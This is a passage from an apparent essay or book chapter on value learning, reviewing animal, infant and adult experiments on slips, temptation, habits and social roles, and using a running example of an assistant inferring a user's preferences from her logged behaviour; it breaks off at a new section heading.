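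Josep Call and colleagues first ran the unwilling-or-unable test in 2004 with twelve chimpanzees, a year before Behne and colleagues published their study of babies. A man fed the chimpanzees through a hole in a clear panel and sometimes held the food back. In some cases he was unwilling to pass it, and teased the chimpanzee with the food, ate it himself or just stared at it. In others he was unable to, because he dropped it or the hole was too small. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, explains that each unwilling action had two unable counterparts that looked much like it. In his summary, the chimpanzees grew impatient when the man was unwilling and stayed patient when he was unable, regardless of the specific action. Tomasello thinks it obvious that they understood the man's goals.

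*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) gives a less tidy account of the results. The chimpanzees begged and protested more when the man teased them than when something blocked the food, but not significantly more than when he was clumsy. They left sooner when he teased them than when he was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when something blocked the food. Neither measure distinguished teasing from both kinds of inability. In an earlier experiment that Tomasello describes, chimpanzees showed no preference for a person who spilled their juice by accident over one who poured it on the floor.

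Canteloup and Meunier ran a similar test with fifteen Tonkean macaques, using raisins. In the unwilling condition, the experimenter moved a raisin back and forth near a feeding hole without letting the monkey take it. In the unable condition, she made the same movements but hit a shutter that covered the hole. In the third condition, she moved a pebble and left the raisin on the table. The monkeys spent 35 percent of the time trying to grab what she was holding when she was unwilling, 14 percent when she was unable and 6 percent when she had the pebble. They also threatened her more when she was unwilling, though still for less than half a percent of the time.

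A closed shutter gives a monkey good reason not to grab for food, whatever it thinks of the person behind the shutter. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that the macaques may have predicted their chances of getting food just from the experimenter's movements, other cues and the physical obstacle. The macaques also begged least from the unwilling experimenter, whereas the chimpanzees had begged more when an experimenter teased them than when something blocked the food. Researchers have taken these opposite reactions as signs of the same understanding. A difference in behaviour between conditions shows that an animal noticed something, but not necessarily an intention.

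Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) measured how long dogs waited before taking food that a person had not given them, in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*. An experimenter fed 51 dogs through a gap in a transparent partition. She then pulled a piece of food away, dropped it or found the gap blocked, and each time left the food on her side, where the dogs could walk round and take it. On average, a dog spent 43 percent of its total waiting time in trials where she pulled the food away, 32 percent where she dropped it and 25 percent where the gap was blocked. The dogs seemed more reluctant to take food that she had deliberately kept from them.

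Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that dogs may simply have learned, from a lifetime of training around food, that they won't get it when a hand pulls it back. Völter and colleagues add that the experimenter in that study said "ha-ha!", "oops!" or "oh!" depending on the condition, and that dogs are used to eating food that falls on the floor. In their two experiments, the 96 dogs couldn't reach the food. In the first, the experimenter wore a mask and kept silent in the test trials. The dogs still reacted more impatiently to teasing than to inability, and computerised 3D tracking of their bodies confirmed the difference.

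That answers the objections about tone of voice and dropped food, but the dogs could still have been responding to the movement of the hand. They also showed no measurable preference between the experimenters afterwards. A value learner could use learned cues like these too, but it also has to apply what it learns from one failure to its later dealings with the person, which these dogs apparently did not do.

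### Signs of a slip

These experiments suggest four signs that a person did not get the outcome they wanted. Each sign has a counterpart in an assistant's log but can also have another cause.

| Sign | In Ana's log | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted movement | An order that stops halfway through | The doorbell rang |
| Retrying | Four attempts to book the same class | The page was slow to load |
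| Correction | Decaffeinated coffee out of the basket, ordinary coffee in | She changed her mind |
| Expressed surprise | A message to the shop about the wrong coffee | The shop sent the wrong packet |

The adult with the toys showed no surprise and the children still worked out what he wanted, so surprise isn't necessary, though it may be useful when it appears. According to *A construct divided*, eight-month-olds already expect people to look pleased once they reach a goal, so a person who gets something and looks dismayed probably wanted something else.

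The assistant can include slips in its calculation by adding a term for them:

P(click given goal) = (1 − s) × P(click if nothing slips) + s × P(click if the hand slips)

Suppose a page offers only ordinary and decaffeinated coffee. Ana always tries to click on the one she wants, but in 3 percent of cases she slips and hits the other. From her earlier orders, the assistant estimates a 70 percent probability that she wants ordinary coffee. When she clicks on decaffeinated, that probability falls to 7 percent, because slips are rare.

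Then she goes back within two seconds. Say people do this 80 percent of the time after a slip and 5 percent of the time after clicking on what they wanted. The probability that she wants ordinary coffee rises to 54 percent. When she clicks on ordinary coffee, it reaches 97 percent. If a learner ignored her going back and treated the two clicks as separate choices, the clicks would cancel out and the probability would return to 70 percent.

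If Ana returns the decaffeinated coffee three weeks later, she may have wanted it, tried it and disliked it, rather than ordered it by mistake. If she did order it by mistake but never notices, none of the four signs will appear, and the assistant can judge only from her earlier orders.

### Why the assistant shouldn't discard failures

An assistant that recognises a slip can still use it to infer what the person was aiming at. Suppose the shop lists ten products in a column, Ana clicks on the fifth, goes back at once, and then her connection drops. If slips nearly always land on a neighbouring row, she probably wanted the fourth or sixth product, so the click narrows the likely candidates from ten to two.

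Deleting failed attempts also biases the record towards things that are easy to get. Suppose Ana tries four times to book a swimming class that is always full, and goes to a gym that always has room. A list of completed bookings would show an interest in the gym and none in swimming. Her repeated attempts may be some of the best evidence in the log, because they took effort and brought her nothing that would explain why she kept trying.

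The assistant shouldn't assume that a person wanted the result of a failed attempt. Someone who types the wrong password five times is probably trying to log in. For each possible goal, the assistant should ask how likely this failure would be if the person were pursuing it. An attempt that nearly achieves one goal is usually evidence for that goal, because someone pursuing most other goals would be unlikely to act that way.

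### A doughnut on the way to the café

People can also carry out an action perfectly and still get something they didn't want. De Font-Reaulx's shopper Ben wanted tuna but took the anchovies because he was wrong about what was in the can. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a value learner that allows for false beliefs and temptation.

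For temptation they use hyperbolic discounting, a model in which a reward loses value with delay, and loses it fastest over the first few steps. A reward that is d steps away counts for

reward ÷ (1 + k × d)

where k measures how impatient the person is. In one of their examples, a woman called Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she turns in there. Another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started. If she had preferred the café all along, she should have kept walking, and if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she should have gone to the nearer branch.

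Suppose k is 1, and the café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is four steps away, the one on her route is five, and the café is seven. The café counts for 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, and a doughnut from the nearer shop counts for 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop on her route, a doughnut counts for its full 6. The café is still two steps away and counts for only 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

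An observer can work backwards from Alice's choices to her preferences. If the doughnut is worth 6 to her, the café must be worth more than 9.6, or she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than 18, or she would have walked on. Alice ended up with a doughnut, but on these assumptions the observer can infer that she values the café more.

Alice doesn't foresee her own weakness. Another character, Beth, foresees hers and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues gave their model data on three outings by one person, two that ended with doughnuts and one that followed Beth's route to the café. The model estimated a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

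The researchers then showed the same three outings to 50 people, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the earlier figure, although that was a degree of belief and this is a share of people. The margin of error on the 54 percent was 7 points either way, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Still, if people had simply counted visits, nearly all would have answered doughnuts.

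In another experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the farther one better. Beth's route also led past a noodle shop that had closed in this version, and some people thought she was heading there without knowing it was shut. The model and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations of each route, though false beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than temptation.

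Beth's walk could mean that she likes the café or that she likes noodles, depending on what she knew. A learner may also wrongly blame temptation for choices that people are happy with. If Ana eats doughnuts every day, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she secretly wants vegetables just because they are healthier. It needs evidence from her own behaviour, such as a detour like Beth's or a complaint afterwards.

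### Plans that couldn't have worked

Alice abandoned a workable plan, but people also follow plans that were never going to work, as when they go out to fetch something and lock themselves out of the house. In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published a method for inferring goals from such behaviour. It assumes bounded planning, in which people think only some way ahead, act on that partial plan and then think again. The method keeps many guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and updates them with each new action. In the researchers' tests, it identified goals more accurately than standard Bayesian versions of inverse reinforcement learning, including when the path involved failure and backtracking.

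A puzzle like those these researchers use shows why the assumption matters. A player wants one of two gems. The near gem is behind one locked door, and the far gem is behind that door and a second one. Opening a door uses up a key. The player picks up only one key, opens the first door, walks past the near gem to the second door and cannot open it.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a player is equally likely to want either gem. A player who wants the near gem takes one key 99 percent of the time and walks past the gem 2 percent of the time. A careful player who wants the far gem takes only one key 1 percent of the time and walks on to the second door 98 percent of the time. The observer sees the player take one key and walk past the near gem. If the observer assumes careful planning, the probability that the player wants the far gem is still only 33 percent. If the observer instead allows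 a 40 percent chance that the player didn't think as far as the second door, and so took only one key, the probability rises to 95 percent.

In 2021, Arwa Alanqary and colleagues compared a model of this kind with human judgements. Their model also allowed for people confusing their goal with a similar one, or making a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Participants watched players attempt a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and a block-stacking task, and judged what the players were trying to achieve. The model explained the participants' judgements better than the alternatives did.

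A value learner must limit how much it allows for mistakes. If it could treat every action as a failed attempt at any goal, no behaviour would count as evidence against a goal. The learner could then never conclude that none of the goals it is considering fits, which is sometimes the right conclusion.

### When people label the behaviour

Human judgement is a convenient standard for these models, but Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority for further work. Adults may be too ready to interpret actions as deliberate. In 2008, Evelyn Rosset gave people sentences about things that can happen on purpose or by accident, such as "He set the house on fire". Those who had to answer quickly judged more actions to be intentional. When Rosset asked for free descriptions without mentioning accidents, people again gave more intentional interpretations, even of actions that are typically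 accidental. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow published evidence against this bias in 2012.

If the bias is real, it will affect any value learner that relies on people to label behaviour. Suppose 50 of Ana's 1,000 clicks are slips, and the labellers recognise only half of them. The learner then trains on 25 accidental clicks as if they were intentional. Adding more labellers with the same bias wouldn't help.

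Rosset's results suggest giving labellers enough time and listing "accident" among the possible answers. Labellers should also see what happened after the click, because they can't take a correction into account if the clip ends before it.

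## Habits: does the action still follow the value of its outcome?

An assistant looking for mistakes finds none in Ana's drive to work, because she gets where she meant to go and never turns back. The drive may still be a habit, which would make it poor evidence of what she likes. To recognise a habit, the assistant has to find out whether the action would change if its outcome lost its value, or if there were a better way to get the same thing.

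### Stored values and plans

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of choosing an action. In model-based control, a person plans by using what they know about the world to work out where each action would lead, then picks the best. In model-free control, they store a value for each action, roughly the average reward it has brought so far, and favour actions with high values.

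Suppose Ana has driven the old road 200 times and each drive was worth 5 to her, so its stored value is 5. She then reads about a new road, which would be worth 6. If she plans, she takes the new road the next morning, but if she relies on stored values, she stays on the old one, because she has never driven the new road and has no rewards from it to average. Stored values also change slowly after bad experiences. If traffic cuts the value of each drive on the old road to 3, ten such drives lower her average only from 5 to 4.9.

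Using stored values takes less time and attention than planning. People rely more on stored values when they have to hold something else in memory, and they respond faster when they use stored values. Many researchers think planning controls behaviour at first, while the stored values are still poor estimates, and that control shifts to the stored values as they improve.

Stored values and habits differ slightly, though researchers often treat them as the same. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* that a stored value still depends on reward, whereas an established habit is a link between a situation and a response.

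### Adams's rats

The classic test for habit comes from a 1982 experiment by C. D. Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent, and later gave the rats the lever again. Moderately trained rats didn't press it, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. Their stored value for pressing was still high, because pressing had never brought them food they didn't want.

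*Goals and Habits in the Brain* defines an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the person or animal wants that outcome when choosing. Each condition has a laboratory test. In outcome devaluation, which Adams used, experimenters make the outcome worthless and check whether the action continues. In contingency degradation, they leave the outcome's value unchanged but break its link to the action, for instance by delivering food more often when the animal doesn't perform the action.

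In 1985, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson argued that habits develop when an animal stops experiencing any connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. This may matter more than the amount of practice. A rat that presses a lever steadily all day never finds out what happens when it presses less. Ana is in a similar position if she takes the same road every morning.

An animal can also perform one action from habit and another in pursuit of a goal. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but how often they licked and checked for it still followed its value.

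### Why the tests work badly on people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that training had a similar effect in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snack foods, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that food afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing.

Other laboratories have repeatedly failed to find this effect. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failures to induce habits experimentally. Two later teams, led by Pool and Gera, also found that longer training made no difference. In both studies, most participants kept pressing for the food they had just filled up on, however long they had trained, and both teams concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit.

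In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food because they could save it for later rather than having to eat it on the spot. Some might also have stopped eating before they were full, to avoid looking greedy.

They therefore repeated the experiment with money. The 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars or diamonds, each of which added the same amount to their pay. One group trained for one day and the other for three. They then told the students in a message that one of the two rewards would now reduce their earnings, and the students went on pressing without seeing any rewards.

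Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost them money, and the amount of training made no significant difference. The researchers also classed 71 of the 107 participants as having adjusted strongly and 36 as having adjusted less, though most of the 36 had still cut back somewhat. The weaker adjusters made up 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days, the opposite of what we would expect if more training strengthened habits.

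Participants who disliked the devalued reward less also adjusted less (correlation 0.32). The researchers found the same pattern, but weaker, when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams (0.20 and 0.28). Many of the apparent habits were therefore probably goal-directed actions by people who still wanted the outcome or had misunderstood the instructions. The correlations are modest, though, and the experiment had no comparison group with food. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also acknowledge that their sorting was flawed, because some participants had pressed so little to begin with that they counted as weak adjusters even though they had stopped pressing for the devalued reward altogether.

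An assistant could make the same mistakes. If Ana's doctor tells her to give up caffeine and she keeps buying ordinary coffee, the assistant might conclude that she buys it out of habit. But she may be ignoring the doctor, or buying it for her brother.

Contingency degradation has not worked any better. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 participants. During training, pressing a key brought coins 60 percent of the time and not pressing brought none. Each participant practised one response about four times as much as another. In the test, the rate for pressing stayed the same, but not pressing brought coins 90 percent of the time.

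In the largest experiment, participants pressed in 91 percent of the available seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 40 percent for the heavily practised response and 38 percent for the other. People who kept pressing tended to believe it still brought the coins, so they were acting sensibly on a mistaken belief.

Molinero and colleagues think the test was not sensitive enough to detect any habits the participants had formed, because people with time to think can override a habit. In an earlier experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people learned which key to press for each of several symbols, then learned new keys for some of them. When they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they pressed the old keys more often after long practice than after short practice. With more time, the difference disappeared.

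Some results are more promising. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a game on their own phones made people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but its designers have not yet compared it with other habit tests or with everyday habits. When Nebe and colleagues compared six laboratory tasks, they found no evidence that the tasks measured the same thing, and no association with the habits people reported in daily life. A person's score on a laboratory test is therefore currently weak evidence of whether they drive to work out of habit.

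### Whether observers allow for habit

If people readily recognise each other's habits, a value learner could learn to do so from their judgements. Gershman and colleagues tested whether people can recognise habits, using a situation very like Ana's. They showed 264 people a map on which someone travelled between work and home, taking the shorter of two routes either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened, and participants predicted what the traveller would do.

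After two trips, 94 percent of people predicted that the traveller would take the shortcut, and after eight trips, 86 percent did. They were probably too confident that the traveller would choose the efficient route, since in another study, most participants who had run through a virtual maze nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The drop from 94 to 86 percent may not show that people took habit into account, because eight trips are also better evidence than two that the traveller likes the familiar route.

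In two further experiments, people estimated how likely a commuter called Bob was to miss the shortcut. When the question mentioned that he might have formed a habit, their estimates rose with the number of days he had been commuting, from about 30 percent after five days to around 50 percent, where they levelled off. When the question didn't mention habit, the number of days made no significant difference. People have the concept of habit, but in these experiments they did not reliably think of it without a prompt.

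They used it more readily in a story about a man starting a new job. His employer has warned him that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 when his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned anticlockwise.

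Other versions varied how he acted. When the knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average prediction was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first. In another experiment, the average across both kinds of home was 67 if he was concentrating and 54 if he was preoccupied with a meeting. Preoccupation made the most difference when his old habit was wrong for the new door.

His history also affected how people explained the mistake. When his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, 32 of 41 participants attributed the mistake to what he was used to, and when they turned clockwise, 27 of 41 called it an accident. However, each participant read both versions, which may have drawn attention to the knobs at home, as Gershman and colleagues partly acknowledge. Anyone who asks people to label behaviour should therefore tell them what the person used to do and offer "habit" as a possible answer.

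### Finding habits without a laboratory

An assistant can't make Ana ill to see whether she keeps buying bread, but it can observe what she does when prices or her needs change. Suppose Ana bought milk for her brother while he was staying with her. If she still buys a carton every week after he has left, and pours it away, her shopping no longer follows the value of the milk. Like the mice, she may be showing what she wants in one action, pouring the milk away, while another, buying it, runs on habit. An assistant that sees only her purchases would miss the evidence that she no longer wants the milk.

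*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* suggests a way to tell from ordinary behaviour whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. A goal-directed action correlates more strongly with whether it brings the outcome the person wants, and a habit with where and when it happens. The paper's example is Tom, who has a beer after work. If he drinks it to get drunk, another drink of the same strength will do just as well. If he drinks it out of habit, his drinking should depend more on coming home from work than on whether he wants to be drunk.

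The best changes for this purpose are ones the person knows about but isn't reminded of when acting, because too obvious a change may interrupt the habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which a new context or an unexpected reward made habitual behaviour goal-directed again. A "road closed" sign could do the same to a driver. In Adams's experiment, the lever looked the same, and the rats had learned elsewhere that the food was bad.

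Speed is a weaker clue. Habitual actions are quick, and time pressure makes them more likely, so a purchase made two seconds after opening the app is more likely to be habitual than one made after ten minutes of comparing products. But people also act quickly when they are sure of what they want. Speed should count for more when other evidence suggests a habit.

Logs often contain good evidence about how stable a behaviour's context is. *Habits, Quick and Easy* found that frequency and a stable context each predicted how automatically people exercised, washed their hands, smoked and took medication. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* bases its model of habit strength on repetition in the same context. Such a model can help an assistant predict what Ana will do, but it doesn't show whether she wants to do it.

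People's choices may be better evidence of their preferences when their usual context changes. If Ana spends a week at her sister's house, she has to choose a driving route to work without her usual cues, so her choices that week are better evidence than a month of drives from home.

### Ana's old route

The new road resembles the shortcut on the map. It is not a case of outcome devaluation, because Ana still wants to get to work. Her continued use of the old road makes a habit plausible, but she may also like that road, and how regularly she takes it does little to distinguish the two explanations. If she prefers it to the new one by three units, with β at 2, she will take it on 99.8 percent of mornings even without a habit.

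The assistant needs to observe a morning when the two explanations predict different choices. Suppose she hears on the radio that repairs will slow the old road the next day, making it four units worse for her. If she chooses afresh and normally prefers the old road by three units, she will now take it only 12 percent of the time. Suppose that out of habit she would still take it 80 percent of the time. If she does take it, the odds in favour of habit rise by a factor of 6.7. The assistant might also see her turn towards the office on a day off when she is due at the dentist, which would be hard to explain by a liking for the road.

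Even without such a morning, the assistant can include in its calculation its doubt about whether she chose each drive. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that habit produced all five drives, whatever she thinks of the road, and a 20 percent chance that she chose afresh each morning. The five drives then multiply the odds that she values the old road one unit more, rather than one unit less, by only 1.13. When the assistant treated them as separate choices, they multiplied those odds by about 22,000.

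### What a habit shows about the past

The old road was once Ana's quickest way to work, so her habit is evidence that she wanted a quick journey when she formed it. If the assistant has records from that period, it should learn from her early drives and give much less weight to the later repetitions. If its records begin last week, it can only guess what other roads she could have taken then.

The strength of a habit is weak evidence of how much a person valued the outcome. Nebe and colleagues varied how often people chose an option independently of its value, and found that choosing it more often strengthened the habit. For example, Ana may have a very strong habit of locking her door but no habit of visiting her favourite restaurant.

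Some habits also reflect preferences that people still hold. The participants in *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* planned useful habits in advance and connected each one with a long-term goal. If Ana had trained herself to run every morning, an assistant that dismissed all habits would ignore her deliberate decision to become a runner. It should treat that decision as evidence of her preference, without counting the hundredth run as a separate choice.

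### Learning from someone who is still learning

Before people settle into a routine, they often try things out because they don't yet know what they like or how to get it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing how rewarding each one was.

One approach assumes only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average shortfall in reward, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by guessing that the best action is whatever the person did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's.

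But the observer can't recover the full set of preferences. The proof uses the example of someone who takes the same action every time. They may want only what that action brings, or they may like every option equally, and in both cases they have nothing to regret. The observer can't tell from their actions which is true, however long it watches and whatever method it uses. An assistant that sees Ana take the old road every day has the same problem, even if she isn't acting out of habit.

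More is possible if the person is a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates approach the true rewards over time. The observer records the share p of occasions on which the person takes each action, and calculates

R(action) = (1/β) × (ln p(action) − average of ln p over all actions)

Here the rewards are scaled to add up to zero. If someone takes three routes 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time and β is 2, their rewards are 0.53, −0.09 and −0.44. The paper proves a limit on the method's total error, and if the person learns fast enough, the average error shrinks as observations accumulate. The method requires the observer to know β and the person to try every action at least once.

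This method would give badly wrong results for a habit because it treats repetition as preference. If Ana took the old road 98 percent of the time purely from habit, the method would infer that she values that road 1.9 units more than the new one.

A person who is still learning what their actions do can sometimes reveal more about their preferences than one who already knows. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the results are so unreliable that each action produces either fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. But a learner who tries the first action, gets a banana and then repeats the action probably likes bananas. To infer this, an observer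 has to see the fruit as well as the choices.

Giles and Chan also simulated people finding their way around a small grid, with 25 possible reward functions. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour was fixed, its final probability for the true reward function was barely above the initial 4 percent. The earliest journeys misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording their behaviour. An observer that allowed for learning but got some details of the process wrong usually did much better.

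An assistant should therefore pay close attention to what Ana does after trying something new. If she takes the new road again the next morning, she has gone against her routine, which is good evidence that she prefers the new road. If she returns to the old road, she may have disliked the new one, or she may have gone back out of habit.

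## Social scripts, roles and copied actions

Ana's drive is her own habit, but nearly everyone in her town would answer a neighbour with "fine, thanks". An assistant trying to recognise a script can therefore look at what other people do in the same situation, though this evidence is less useful for recognising a personal habit.

### The restaurant

In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who were working on AI programs that could understand stories, proposed that people know a script for each kind of familiar occasion. Their best-known example is a restaurant visit. The customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves, while the waiter takes the order and brings the food and the bill. Someone who hears only that a man ordered a steak and left a large tip will assume he ate the steak.

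Eickers (2023) emphasises in *Scripts and Social Cognition* that a script includes what people ought to do as well as what they usually do. A customer needs no theory about a baker's desires to expect the baker to hand over a loaf on request, which a stranger carrying a loaf in the street wouldn't do. Scripts also combine, so an angry customer in a bakery may complain about the wait or raise his voice while still recognisably buying bread.

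The restaurant script leaves some things open, such as the size of the tip, and Schank and Abelson allowed for detours when something unexpected happens. The fixed parts reveal little about a particular customer. If Ana asks for the bill at the end of every meal, an assistant that treats this as a free choice will wrongly conclude that she likes getting the bill. Her choice of soup over salad is much better evidence of what she likes, because the script requires her to order something but doesn't specify what.

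### The institutional stance

Most research on how people understand each other concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have a second, equally powerful way of making sense of behaviour, which is to interpret it in terms of roles and the rules attached to them.

Jara-Ettinger and Dunham argue that beliefs and desires help explain what people do when they are free to do as they like. But much of social life consists of people acting within roles, and there the rules of the role predict behaviour. They propose that people represent these rules with a kind of mental grammar, which combines roles into larger structures much as a language combines words into sentences. This would explain how someone can quickly work out who does what in an unfamiliar organisation. They think the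 ability appears early in childhood and has precursors in other social species, but that only humans can use it to build new structures. Thinking about institutions in this way also lets people create and change them.

Some actions are hard even to describe without mentioning roles. In *Institutional Actors*, Noyes, Keil and Dunham give the example of officiating at a wedding, which is possible only because the institution of marriage exists. An observer who knew all of the official's desires but had never heard of marriage would see only someone reading aloud to a couple.

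Experiments suggest that people quickly use roles to predict behaviour. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger asked 300 people to read short stories a few words at a time, pressing a key to reveal each part. In one story, the reader puts money and a pack of gum on a shop counter. Either the cashier takes the money, the cashier takes the gum, or the reader's friend takes the money, and whoever took it says "Thank you." Across three stories of this kind, people read the final words roughly 0.4 seconds faster when the person in the role had done what the role requires. Later, 91 percent correctly recalled who had acted when it was the person in the role, compared with 70 percent when it was someone outside the role.

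A second study, with another 300 people, found the same for knowledge. Readers slowed down more when a fellow hotel guest mentioned that the alarm clock in their room was broken than when the housekeeper did.

These results show that roles shape expectations within about a second, but people may still be thinking about minds when they use roles. A reader might expect the cashier to take the money because cashiers want to be paid. The claim that the two ways of understanding are equally powerful goes well beyond this evidence. At the end of December 2025, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* was inviting commentaries from other researchers to publish with the article, according to the blog post *The Institutional Stance* (Bownds, 2025).

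The psychologists Tomer Ullman and Ilona Bass study how people recognise that someone is acting automatically. In *When Other People Feel Like "Robots"*, they use the example of a barista who asks whether a customer would like milk. The customer probably doesn't consider the beliefs and desires behind the question, because the barista is just following the coffee-shop script.

### Doing a job and liking it

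Anything a person does in a role could be due to the role, to personal liking or to both. Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, turned this into a model by adding a term to the reward function:

R(task) = R(personal) + R(role)

The second term is the same for every task in the role and zero for all other tasks. An observer who sees a series of choices can then use Bayes' rule to estimate both terms together.

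People reveal more about their preferences when they depart from a role than when they comply with it. Suppose Ana has a free hour at the office and can either file invoices, which is part of her job, or design a poster for the summer party, which isn't. She files the invoices. The assistant is considering two hypotheses, that she likes filing one unit more than designing posters or one unit less, with β at 2. If it ignores her job, her choice multiplies the odds that she prefers filing by 7.4. If it assumes that doing her job is worth one extra unit to her, the factor drops to 2.0. Under the same assumption, designing the poster would have multiplied the odds that she prefers posters by 28, because she would have chosen it in spite of her job.

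Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Fifty adults saw a freelance worker choose between pairs of tasks, four times in each of 21 trials. Two of the four possible tasks belonged to the job and were paid. Participants then rated how much the worker cared about the job and how much she liked each task. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with the model's estimates, but at 0.92 with those of a much cruder method that counts how often the worker chose each task.

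In a second experiment with 50 new participants, the researchers picked trials on which the methods disagreed. Participants' judgements now had a correlation of 0.95 with counting, while their correlation with the full model fell to 0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants judged mostly by how often the worker had chosen a task, but they made a small allowance for her role. Among tasks she had chosen equally often, they tended to think she liked the job's tasks less than the others, as the full model predicts and counting does not.

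This matters for a value learner trained on human judgements. If labellers see Ana file invoices every day, they will probably overestimate how much she enjoys it, even when they know it is her job. The designer would do better to model the role explicitly.

### A lamp switched on with the forehead

Scripts often contain steps with no obvious use, and copying experiments test how children decide which of these to adopt. *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) adapted an experiment by Meltzoff in which an adult switched on a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. In this version, some fourteen-month-olds saw her do this while she held a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, and others saw her do it with her hands free on the table.

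A week later, the babies got to play with the lamp. Of those who had seen the adult with free hands, 69 percent used their foreheads. Of those who had seen her holding the blanket, only 21 percent did, and the rest used their hands.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that babies copy an unusual method only if it seems the most sensible one available, which applies the efficiency principle to a single step of an action. When the blanket kept the adult's hands busy, she had a reason to use her head that the babies didn't share. When her hands were free, she had apparently chosen her forehead over an easier method, so there might be a good reason for it.

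Later evidence supports the pattern better than the explanation. In a later experiment with the lamp and a box that made sounds when the adult sat on it, individual fourteen-month-olds adapted their copying as her constraints changed. But a group at the Max Planck Society suspected that the blanket had just distracted the babies. They let babies get used to it for five minutes before the demonstration, and copying in the hands-occupied condition rose to around 70 percent, according to a press release from the society. If babies had been reasoning about the adult's hands, a longer look at the blanket should not have made them copy more.

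Moritz Daum, who led the group, said this ruled out rational thinking as the explanation. That conclusion is too strong for one experiment, since babies who had grown used to the blanket might have stopped treating it as an obstacle. Still, the experiment is serious evidence against the original account.

Sperotto's *Rationality or Resonance* (2012) discusses the original explanation alongside a rival one, motor resonance. On this view, seeing an action activates a baby's plan for it only if the baby can already make that movement. Babies lean on their hands when they lower their heads, so they could already do what the adult with her hands on the table did, but not what the adult clutching a blanket did. Harold Bekkering, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, was also among the researchers who proposed this alternative in 2011.

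Chimpanzees have shown a similar pattern. In 2007 David Buttelmann and colleagues tested six chimpanzees that humans had raised. A person operated devices with an unusual part of the body, such as a foot, either by choice or because the usual method wasn't possible. The chimpanzees copied the unusual method more often when the person could have used the usual one. The result is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and all the animals had lived closely with people.

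The rule that Gergely and colleagues attributed to babies is a good one for a value learner, whether or not babies or chimpanzees follow it. If Ana signs for a parcel with her left hand while holding a bag in her right, the bag explains her choice of hand. If both hands are free, the assistant should look for another reason.

### Steps that accomplish nothing

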